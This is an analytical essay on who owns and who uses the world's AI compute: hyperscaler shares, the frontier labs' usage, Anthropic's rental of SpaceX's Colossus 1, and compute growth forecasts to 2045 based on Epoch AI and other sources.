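The machines of 2007 also contained much capacity that their owners could barely use. Hilbert and López made a separate, incomplete count of processors built for one purpose, such as those in household appliances, modems and graphics cards. These processors had 59% of all the capacity counted in 1986 and 97% in 2007, by which time most of it was in graphics processors. Millions of people had bought the predecessors of today's AI chips to play games and display images. That early lead mattered very little once AI researchers wanted such chips by the thousand, because the new chips were much faster and companies bought them in far larger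 quantities.

### The cloud gathers capacity again

Fast internet connections let people use a distant computer almost as easily as their own, and Amazon began renting out servers by the hour in 2006. Sharing saves money when customers are busy at different times. Suppose ten firms each need 100 servers at their busiest and 10 the rest of the time. They need 1,000 in total if they all buy their own, but a shared pool of 370 is enough if no more than three firms are ever at their busiest at once (3 × 100 + 7 × 10).

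Firms such as Google and Facebook also built large data centres for their own services. Computing capacity could become concentrated again even if people kept their personal computers, as long as capacity in data centres grew faster than capacity elsewhere.

It is hard to say how far this had gone by the end of the 2010s, because Hilbert and López's figures for computing stop in 2007, just as the cloud began to grow. The most familiar later figure is that Amazon received about a third of the world's spending on rented cloud infrastructure. This measures sales rather than computers, and it leaves out the servers that Google used for search and Facebook used for its social network.

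### AI supercomputers move from public to private owners

Better figures exist for AI supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues classified each system in their dataset as private if a company owned it and public if a government body or university did. A third category covers jointly owned systems and private projects with more than a quarter of their funding from a government. The private share of total performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

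Companies also overtook governments as owners of the largest machines. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had 27,648 Nvidia chips and cost about $200 million in 2025 prices. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and hardware worth an estimated $7 billion. El Capitan, the largest public-sector machine, had 22% of Colossus's performance.

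Governments did not stop buying. The performance of the leading public systems grew 1.9 times a year, but that of the leading private systems grew 2.7 times a year. Over six years, a gap of that size multiplies the ratio of private to public performance by about eight:

(2.7 ÷ 1.9)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 8.2

The ratio of the shares changed by nearly the same factor, from 40:60 to 80:15. The leading machines need not grow at the same rate as the whole fleet, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that governments had built machines like Summit for science, whereas companies found that AI models could earn revenue, which attracted investment in larger machines and better models.

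This resembles the 1950s, when governments also bought the first large machines and commercial customers overtook them once computers were useful in business.

The dataset's coverage is uneven as well as low. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and it probably covers governments much better than companies because governments publish more. Pilz and colleagues say that they may therefore have underestimated the shift towards companies. A constant bias would do something different, however. Suppose that the dataset had always included half of all public capacity and a tenth of all private capacity, and leave out the mixed category:

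| | Private share in the dataset | Private share after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 40% | 77% |
| 2025 | 84% | 96% |

Companies would still have gained on governments at the same rate, but they would already have been well ahead in 2019. The shift toward companies is therefore much more certain than the public sector's majority at the start. The shift would be larger than it looks only if companies had become more secretive over the period.

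The dataset may also exaggerate the public decline because it includes a new system only if it has at least 1% of the leading system's performance. In 2019 that meant about 280 of Summit's chips, but by March 2025 it meant about 2,000 of the much faster chips in Colossus. Universities often buy small clusters, so the dataset probably missed more of their new machines each year. Some public researchers also rent machines through the cloud, which the figures count as private.

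## Who owns and who uses AI compute now

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five largest hyperscalers together owned 71%. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, rent almost all their chips. Since May 2026, Anthropic has rented some of its chips from a direct competitor.

### How Epoch AI infers ownership

Chipmakers rarely say how much each customer buys, so Epoch AI has to infer who owns the chips. It first estimates how many of each kind the makers sold, mostly from their revenue and typical prices. Epoch AI then assigns the chips to owners in a different way for each make:

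- Google gets all of its own TPUs and Amazon all of its Trainium chips, because Epoch AI knows of no deliveries to outside buyers before 2026.
- Chinese companies, as a single group, get all of Huawei's chips and the weaker chips that Nvidia and AMD designed for China.
- Meta and Microsoft get most of AMD's chips, on the strength of 2024 estimates by the research firm Omdia.
- For CoreWeave and xAI, Epoch AI works from the capacity of their data centres.

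Most AI compute runs on Nvidia chips, which are also the hardest to assign to owners. Nvidia regularly says that large cloud companies provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Bloomberg and Omdia have estimated each company's share of that half, and Epoch AI compares their estimates with the companies' capital expenditure. For example, the analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Meta would have spent a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia chips than the year before, which seems unlikely because it was rapidly expanding its AI work. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's 2025 share to about 13%.

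Large buyers also pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is bigger than their share of the revenue. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, then a dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies by a factor of:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With half the market and a 10% discount, the factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06.

The main weakness is that the analysts' estimates are old. Nearly all date from 2024 or January 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, so Epoch AI had to extrapolate the shares for most of the stock. Nvidia's own statements are also ambiguous. For most of 2025 it gave a figure for "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to exclude Meta, and at the end of the year it gave one for "hyperscalers", which includes Meta. Misreading such a label could move the total by more than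 ten percentage points.

The AMD figures are even weaker because they rely on one research firm. Epoch AI thinks Meta's share of AMD's main chips in 2025 could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. But AMD sells far fewer chips than Nvidia, so even a large error would not change the ranking much.

### The owners

The table shows estimated holdings at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million H100e sold.

| Owner | H100e | Share |
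|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 6.9 million | 34.5% |
| **All five hyperscalers** | **14.2 million** | **71%** |
| Chinese companies, together | 1.0 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4.3% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 2.8% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |

Google leads because of its TPUs, which account for almost 4 million of its 5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The other four hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia.

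Epoch AI's inputs also allow a rough split of the third row by company. Google accounts for about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and owns 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips. At the same ratio, Microsoft's 21% comes to 2.9 million, Amazon's 9% to 1.2 million and Oracle's 7% to 8% to about 1 million. Amazon also had about 0.9 million H100e of its own Trainium2 chips, and Microsoft and Oracle had some AMD chips. Including these, Microsoft had a little over 3 million, Amazon just over 2 million and Oracle about 1.1 million. The total is about half a million below the 6.9 million in the table.

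The hyperscalers' combined share was 63% in early 2024, but it may not keep rising. Nvidia reported that other customers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. Epoch AI put the five companies' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at 53% for that quarter, compared with over 55% for the full year.

Hyperscalers also use chips they do not own. Microsoft rents capacity from CoreWeave and passes some of it on to its own customers. One unnamed customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. If that customer also rented 72% of CoreWeave's chips, those chips came to about 0.6 million H100e, or 3% of the world total, and the table lists them under CoreWeave.

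Chinese companies together own less AI compute than any one of Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, and their share has fallen over time. Their 5% share excludes smuggled chips, which may total more than the roughly 400,000 H100e that Chinese companies have officially bought from Nvidia since 2022. It also excludes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Oracle, for instance, serves the Chinese company ByteDance from data centres reportedly outside China. So Chinese companies use more compute than they own, although Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close much of the gap with the American hyperscalers.

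### The users

In September 2026, Epoch AI published its first dataset on who uses AI compute. It covers all the compute that five frontier developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models for customers). Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the AI divisions of Google and Meta, and SpaceXAI is the new name for xAI. The last column assumes that 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025.

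| User | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.8% |
| **All five** | **6.13 million** | | **38%** |

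The five leading developers used 6.13 million H100e, about 51% of the lower estimate of 12 million running. OpenAI and Anthropic account for nearly half of that 6.13 million, so other companies own close to half of the compute the five use.

OpenAI's figure is one of the better ones, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 GW of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that capacity into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases each year matched Nvidia's sales mix. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

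The evidence for Anthropic is worse. It comes mainly from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. Epoch AI multiplies its version of that figure by an estimate of how much computing Anthropic's chips do per megawatt:

1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

Anthropic's spending suggests that OpenAI's memo may have overstated Anthropic's capacity, even though OpenAI had an obvious reason to make a rival look small. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, while Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. But Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it also uses many of Amazon's and Google's chips, which are cheaper. Two Amazon campuses alone probably provided it with 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, so a total of around a million is plausible.

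The line between a developer's compute and its cloud provider's is also blurred. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own machines, and Epoch AI leaves that compute out of OpenAI's total. It could be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI does count the equivalent machines for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them. The gap between the two companies would be somewhat wider if Epoch AI treated them alike.

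### How Google and Meta divide their compute

About 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, says that around half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud that year. Google Cloud rents chips to outside customers, but it also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses, so part of the cloud half belongs to DeepMind. Epoch AI adds DeepMind's estimated part of each half:

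0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46%

Only the half-and-half split comes from Alphabet, and the 35% and 57% are largely guesses. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's share of the total could be anywhere from 32% to 67%.

Some evidence suggests that DeepMind gets a lot of Google's compute. Alphabet spent nearly $17 billion in 2025 on a budget line that it describes as mainly shared AI research, close to OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's compute. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Alphabet's own figure. Training does not count as cloud, so if it took 40% of the total, only about 10% would remain for the consumer version of Gemini, search, advertising, maps and Google's other internal uses.

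Meta does not rent out chips on any significant scale, so it divides them mainly between its AI lab and its social networks. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, and analysts guessed in mid-2025 that 50% to 60% of its chips ran recommender systems. But later that year Meta hired AI researchers aggressively, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI estimates the lab's share at a little over half, with a range from 33% to about 80%.

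The central estimates give this approximate breakdown of the chips that each company owned and had running:

| Use | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| AI lab, including running its models | 1.6 million H100e | 0.9 million H100e |
| Other internal uses | 0.7 million | 0.8 million |
| Outside cloud customers | 1.1 million | none |
| **Total running** | **3.4 million** | **1.7 million** |

The table of users lists Meta's lab at 1.0 million because Meta had probably begun renting some extra capacity from cloud companies. DeepMind may well have less compute than OpenAI, even though Google, its parent, owns nearly three times as much as OpenAI uses. Google could change that by moving chips from other work to DeepMind, but it would have to give up cloud revenue or weaken its other products.

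### What the rest of the compute does

The five developers leave about 9.9 million H100e to everyone else. Recommender systems are probably one of the largest uses of that compute. When someone opens Instagram, a recommender system predicts how likely they are to watch, like or click on each of many possible posts and advertisements, then shows the ones with the best scores. These systems now use the same kind of neural network as chatbots. According to Epoch AI, Meta makes trillions of AI recommendations a day and credits them with much of a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos. Meta earns over $200 billion a year from advertising, so even a small improvement in the predictions can pay for a lot of chips.

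The known uses account for a fairly small part of the remainder. Meta's and Google's other internal work takes about 1.5 million H100e, and Chinese companies have perhaps 0.8 million running. Microsoft may use up to 0.4 million to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Tesla reported about 120,000 for training, mainly for self-driving cars. That leaves roughly 7 million H100e, over 40% of all running compute, without a clear breakdown.

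Epoch AI suggests several likely uses. Smaller developers train language models, and many companies run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Others generate images and video or work on biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon have their own AI labs, but little is public about them. Epoch AI counts all the chips available to a user, whether or not they are busy, so the total includes some capacity that is idle at any moment.

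Government-backed projects, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", provided 15% of the company's data-centre revenue in 2025. Governments promote these projects, but companies usually own the chips.

### Ownership is more concentrated than use

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, gives a single figure for each table. Some of the shares are missing, but it is still possible to work out a lower bound. A group's squares add up to the least when its members have equal shares, so the calculation assumes that the four hyperscalers other than Google split their 46% equally. It treats the unlisted owners as too small to matter:

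25² + 4 × 11.5² + 4.3² + 2.8² ≈ 1,180

The index is about 1,240 when the rough split among Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is scaled up to match their total. The unlisted owners could add at most about 95, provided none is larger than CoreWeave, so the true figure is probably between 1,200 and 1,350. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market counts as highly concentrated above 1,800.

The same calculation for the five users gives:

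10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325

If only 12 million H100e were running, it would be nearly 580, still about half the figure for owners.

A low lower bound does not prove that use is less concentrated than ownership, however, because the index for users ignores 62% of the compute and compares whole companies with divisions. Counting all of Google's and Meta's internal use would give Google 14.5% and Meta 11.3%, and the index would rise to about 525. Other users would then have 52% of the compute. Even if each were as large as OpenAI, which has 10.9%, they would add only 52 × 10.9 ≈ 570. The total of about 1,095 would still be below the lower bound for owners, and almost five more users of that size are very unlikely to exist. So ownership does seem to be more concentrated than use.

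Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use, mainly because many users rent. A cloud company counts as one owner but may serve thousands of users. The gap could narrow if OpenAI and Anthropic keep increasing their share of use, or if they buy their own chips. Anthropic has already ordered $21 billion of TPUs, so Google will no longer be the only company that owns them.

### Who holds Colossus 1?

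On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The data centre belongs to SpaceX, which bought xAI and now competes with Anthropic through its chatbot, Grok. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 276,000 H100e, equal to 23% of the total compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said he was comfortable with the deal partly because his company had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a less flattering explanation from Bloomberg, which reported that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Both explanations could be true. A data centre that is poorly suited to its owner's largest training runs can still be very useful to another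 company for serving customers.

The deal did not change the table of owners. Applied to the end-of-2025 figures for users, it would raise Anthropic's compute from 1.19 million to 1.47 million H100e and cut SpaceXAI's from 0.62 million to 0.34 million. The index for users would rise by about 18 points, because compute would move from a smaller user to a larger one.

It is harder to say who controls the compute, because the powers that make up control are in different hands. Anthropic decides what runs on the chips, while SpaceX operates the site and could physically cut the power. SpaceX's power to do so legally depends on the contract, and the two companies have changed the terms since May:

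| | Terms disclosed in May 2026 | Terms disclosed by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion at full capacity |
| Final date | May 2029 | during 2029 |
| Fixed period | about 90 days, by Musk's account | until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
| Notice after that | 90 days, by either side | 90 days, by either side |

The May payment and notice terms come from SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing, which Willison (2026) quotes. The later terms, which cover part of Colossus 2 as well as Colossus 1, come from Anthropic's own filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Anthropic could pay up to $120.5 billion in total, but cancellation would reduce the total.

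Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that either side could have left the deal by early November 2026 under the original terms. Under the new terms, the earliest exits are in early April and late May 2027. Musk said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short original term. A short term makes sense for an owner that may want its chips back, for example if Grok becomes more popular.

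Musk also claimed a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the companies' announcement did not mention such a right, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that the contract includes it. If the right exists, it matters most during the fixed periods, because afterwards SpaceX can end the agreements by giving notice. It would also raise the question of who decides what counts as harm.

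SpaceX could take back the chips, the building and the electricity, but Anthropic would keep the models it had trained there and the money it had earned from them. Anthropic said it would use the site to increase capacity for paying subscribers, so suddenly losing the site would hurt its service unless Anthropic found replacement chips within 90 days, and chips are scarce.

SpaceX would lose a great deal too. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Both companies so have good reasons to continue, though these would weaken if SpaceX found other tenants. Google, the largest owner of AI compute, has already agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October 2026.

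Over a few months, Anthropic has most of the practical control of Colossus 1, and over several years SpaceX has more. But xAI installed most of the chips there in 2024 and early 2025, before SpaceX bought xAI. Chips typically last three to six years, so these will need replacing between about 2027 and 2031. If the agreement lasts until 2029, Anthropic will have used them for much of their working life, and SpaceX will get back many old chips in a building with a valuable power supply.

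## How much compute there may be in the 2040s

The world's stock of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Another twenty years at that rate would multiply it by more than 20 billion, so growth has to slow well before the 2040s. When it slows, and how fast it continues afterward, will determine what share of the compute in the 2040s companies have yet to buy. The larger that share is, the less today's holdings matter.

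### Why present growth cannot last long

Money is the hardest limit on computing growth to overcome. Companies spend roughly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, almost 1% of world economic output, according to Epoch AI. If the world economy grew 3% a year and this spending grew 70% a year, as hyperscalers' capital expenditure did in 2025, that spending would reach about 12% of world output by 2031 and all of it by 2036.

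The slowdown has not started yet. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). The research firm TrendForce expects nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, a rise of about 60% (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Some of that increase will go toward higher component prices rather than extra computing power (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026).

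There are signs that the pace will ease soon afterwards. The bank UBS thinks growth in spending could peak in 2027, according to The Tribune's *Tech giants AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion in 2027*. Oracle expects its own capital expenditure to fall in its 2029 financial year, UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* reports. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave together generated $644 billion of cash after dividends in the year to June 2026, and expects them to invest over $800 billion in 2026, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. The companies can borrow the difference for now, but Moody's warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually hold back spending.

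Larger projects also take longer. In an article on lead times, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result:

| Investment in compute | What the developer waits for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
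| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because a mistake would be ruinous. They prefer to pay for one step, see what it earns and then decide on the next, so the longer each step takes, the more slowly compute grows. At the time, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute and was on course for $1 trillion in about 2030. With lead times taken into account, it would reach $1 trillion in about 2035.

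So far investors have been less cautious than the argument assumes. OpenAI's president said the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The five hyperscalers have committed to over $3 trillion of future spending without waiting to see what their current data centres earn, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Epoch AI also accepts that builders can sometimes move much faster than usual. xAI, for example, finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

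Memory and grid connections are also in short supply. According to Moody's, buyers have already reserved almost all the AI memory that manufacturers will make in 2027 and 2028. A data centre can wait years for a connection to the electricity grid in northern Virginia, and up to ten years in parts of Europe. These shortages matter a great deal for 2028 but less for 2045, because manufacturers have time to build more memory factories and some American data centres are already planning their own power plants.

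### Forecasts to the early 2030s

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, assumes that recent trends continue unless something clearly stands in the way. On that assumption, the world's installed AI computing power would grow by a factor of 2.3 each year, and the largest training run of 2030 would use about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, a thousand times as much as the largest models had used when Epoch AI wrote the study. A cluster capable of such a run would cost about $200 billion. Epoch AI finds no technical obstacle that would clearly prevent such a run by 2030 and considers investment the largest uncertainty.

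The stock of chips tripled in 2025, which is faster growth than the study expected. The study's electricity figures also look much too low. In one worked example, AI's electricity use doubles every year and reaches 640 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030. That implies 40 TWh in 2026, an average of about 4.6 GW, but the chips in Epoch AI's own database already needed over 10 GW in January 2026.

Europe 2031 forecasts much more power, with the world total rising from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031, while growth slows from 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times. It lowers the forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips.

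As a check, Europe 2031 assumes that the world will have about 700 of these machines by 2031. Together they could make enough chips between 2026 and 2031 to use 780–870 GW. If half of their capacity went to AI, AI chips could use at most 390–430 GW, just above the forecast. But the half is an assumption, and if AI received 30%, the limit would be about 230–260 GW, too little to meet the forecast.

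The two forecasts agree better on computing power than on electricity. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading AI supercomputers did 34% more computation per watt each year between 2019 and 2025, mainly because their owners installed newer chips. If that continues, Europe 2031's forecast implies about 53 times as much computing power in 2031 as at the start of 2026:

(370 ÷ 30) × 1.34<sup>5</sup> ≈ 53

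At Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.3 times a year, the stock of compute would grow by a factor of 64 in five years. Both forecasts rely on the same recent history, so their agreement only modestly supports either one. But if investment stays strong, a reasonable central estimate is that the stock will grow from 20 million H100e to about a billion in the early 2030s.

OpenAI also expected its growth to slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses press reports of the company's own spending forecasts to project that its compute will grow at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

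### How a forecast from 2020 has fared

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, assumes that the price of computation will halve about every two and a half years. It projects that the largest training run will cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost will then double every two years until it reaches about 1% of US GDP.

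The price projection has done well. It matches the historical improvement of 30% a year almost exactly, although progress has been faster since 2023.

Cotra's figure for spending in 2025 was the right order of magnitude, but her growth rate now looks too low. Epoch AI puts the compute cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars, counting only the share of the chips' lifetime used in training. That cost has been growing about 2.5 times a year, compared with 1.4 times in her projection. If it kept growing at that rate from $500 million in 2025, it would reach $100 billion in about 2031, rather than in about 2038 as her assumptions imply.

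Hardware prices have followed a fairly steady trend for decades, whereas spending depends on what investors believe about AI. So forecasts for the 2040s differ mostly in how much money they expect to be available for compute.

### If funding stops growing

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that the world may need until about 2050 to repeat the growth in training compute that it is getting between 2022 and 2028. He follows the largest system that developers use to train a single model:

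| Year | Largest training system | Cost | Peak FLOP/s (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | not given | 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4–5 billion | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 2028 | projected | $140 billion | 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

Computing power grew by a factor of about 3.55 a year between 2022 and 2026. Cost rose by a factor of about 2.35 a year from 2024 to 2026, and better price-performance accounted for the rest of the growth. At that pace, a system would cost $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks nobody will pay that much unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

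If the budget stops rising, only price-performance still improves, at about 1.4 times a year. The systems of 2028 would have about 2,000 times the computing power of those of 2022, and another factor of 2,000 would take more than two decades:

log(2,000) ÷ log(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years

This calculation is about single training systems, but the world's total stock of computing power would eventually grow at the same rate if yearly spending on chips stayed constant.

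Two readers of the essay raised good objections. One pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins could shrink, which would make data centres much cheaper. Nesov replied that this could cut costs by at most about 60%, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three. The other reader started from the supply of chips. He expected chip production to grow about 1.3 times a year in the long run and the chips to improve 1.2 times a year, which together give growth of 1.56 times a year. At that rate, the second factor of 2,000 would take 17 years and arrive in about 2045.

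The commercial condition also looks more likely to be met than it did in 2025. A $770 billion system would cost about half what TrendForce expects nine companies to spend in 2027. It would still be a huge risk for any one developer, but the industry may be able to keep raising its budgets a few years longer than Nesov assumed.

### If AI pays for more compute

Nesov treats commercial success as an exception. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model by Epoch AI, it is the main mechanism. The model works as a loop:

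1. Investment buys chips and pays for research that makes hardware and software better.
2. With more compute, AI can do a larger share of the tasks that people do now, and more copies of it can run at once.
3. This raises economic output.
4. Part of the extra output pays for more compute.

Several forces slow the loop down. About 30% of the chip stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so buyers have to replace that much before the stock can grow:

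yearly change in stock = new chips − 30% of existing stock

Rapid expansion also costs more per chip, because factories and suppliers cannot keep up. Hardware progress slows as it approaches a physical ceiling. For example, if the ceiling were 10,000 times today's level, progress would slow to half its original speed once hardware was 100 times better, which is halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale.

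Faster economic growth would greatly increase the amount of compute the world buys, even if AI's share of the economy never rose. Suppose the world always spends 1% of its output on AI and price-performance improves by 30% a year. If the economy grows 3% a year, yearly purchases of computing power are about 340 times as large after twenty years. If it grows 20% a year, they are about 7,300 times as large.

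Economic growth of 20% a year would be far outside historical experience. In the default simulations in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), it can happen once AI has automated about 30% of economically useful tasks. Potlogea and Ho also ran a more cautious version, in which investors are uncertain, developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and displaced workers do not find other tasks. In that version, the world economy still grew 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

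The main reason to doubt these results is that the model fits current investment badly. In the default simulation, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 25 times what companies are spending in 2026. Adding investor uncertainty and the research problem lowers the figure only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho call the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they are not sure why the model differs so much from reality.

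Part of the explanation may be that the model has a single planner who invests for the good of everyone, whereas real companies invest for profit and cannot be sure of getting their money back. The model also relies on an assumption about how much compute it takes to automate all work, which nobody knows. Potlogea and Ho say they built the model for qualitative insights, and it is more useful for showing how AI could finance its own expansion than for predicting how much compute there will be.

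### The physical limits of present chips

However much money is available, chips have to do their work with a limited supply of energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient the present type of chip can become. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. It loses energy in two main ways, by switching transistors and by charging the wires between them:

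energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy of a switch, and a reliable switch needs about ten to a hundred times that minimum. The number of switches depends on the circuit. A simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each operation, but a practical chip also needs control circuits. Ho and colleagues therefore allowed for 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. They chose similar ranges for the wires and the voltage, then drew many random combinations to see which limits were plausible.

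The paper's central estimate of the efficiency limit is 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule. Assuming that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, this is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100. The uncertainty is large, with one standard deviation either way giving a range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

If efficiency keeps improving by 34% a year, a 200-fold gain takes about 18 years. Starting from the H100, which arrived in 2022 and 2023, chips would reach the central estimate of the limit in about 2041. Efficiency gains could therefore continue through the 2030s and stop in the early 2040s.

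Growth could also slow much earlier. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) casts doubt on whether the recent rates will last, because many recent gains came from methods that may soon run out, such as using numbers with fewer bits and joining several pieces of silicon into one processor.

The most important objection in the other direction is that the limit applies only to present technology. Ho and colleagues leave out reversible computing, which would recover much of the energy that ordinary chips lose as heat, as well as analogue chips and chips that calculate inside their memory. Reversible chips would need a substantial redesign, but computing can change a great deal in twenty years. Few people in 1950 would have predicted that the computers of 1970 would use transistors.

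An efficiency limit also sets a minimum price for computing. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 costs about $30,000 to buy and about $3,000 in electricity over five years. If a chip with the same speed and power cost only $3,000, electricity would be half the total. Further cuts to the chip's price would help less and less, and holders with cheap electricity would have a growing advantage.

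The Earth's ability to get rid of heat is a much more distant limit. *GATE* sets this limit by assuming that computing uses 1% of the solar energy that reaches the planet and that chips are near the efficiency limit of CMOS technology. That would allow tens of millions of times today's computing power.

### Slow, middle and fast paths to 2045

The rows in the next table are illustrative calculations, not published forecasts. Each path starts from the 370 GW that Europe 2031 projects for 2031. On the fast path, capacity keeps growing by 25% a year, the rate Europe 2031 projects by then, and on the other two, growth slows further. The efficiency gains cover 2026 to 2045. The 200-fold gain is close to both the recent trend and the central estimate of the limit for CMOS, and the smaller gains allow for slower progress.

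| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in power after 2031 | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Power in 2045 | 1,400 GW | 2,600 GW | 8,400 GW |
| Gain in computation per watt | 10× | 50× | 200× |
| Computing power compared with 2026 | 470× | 4,400× | 56,000× |
| Average yearly growth in computing power | 38% | 55% | 78% |
| Today's 30 GW as a share of power in 2045 | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

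The slow path grows by an average of 38% a year, close to Nesov's rate for a world where funding has stopped rising. The middle path grows at close to the 56% a year that his reader expected. The fast path needs something like the feedback in *GATE*, because an economy growing at its usual rate could hardly supply the electricity.

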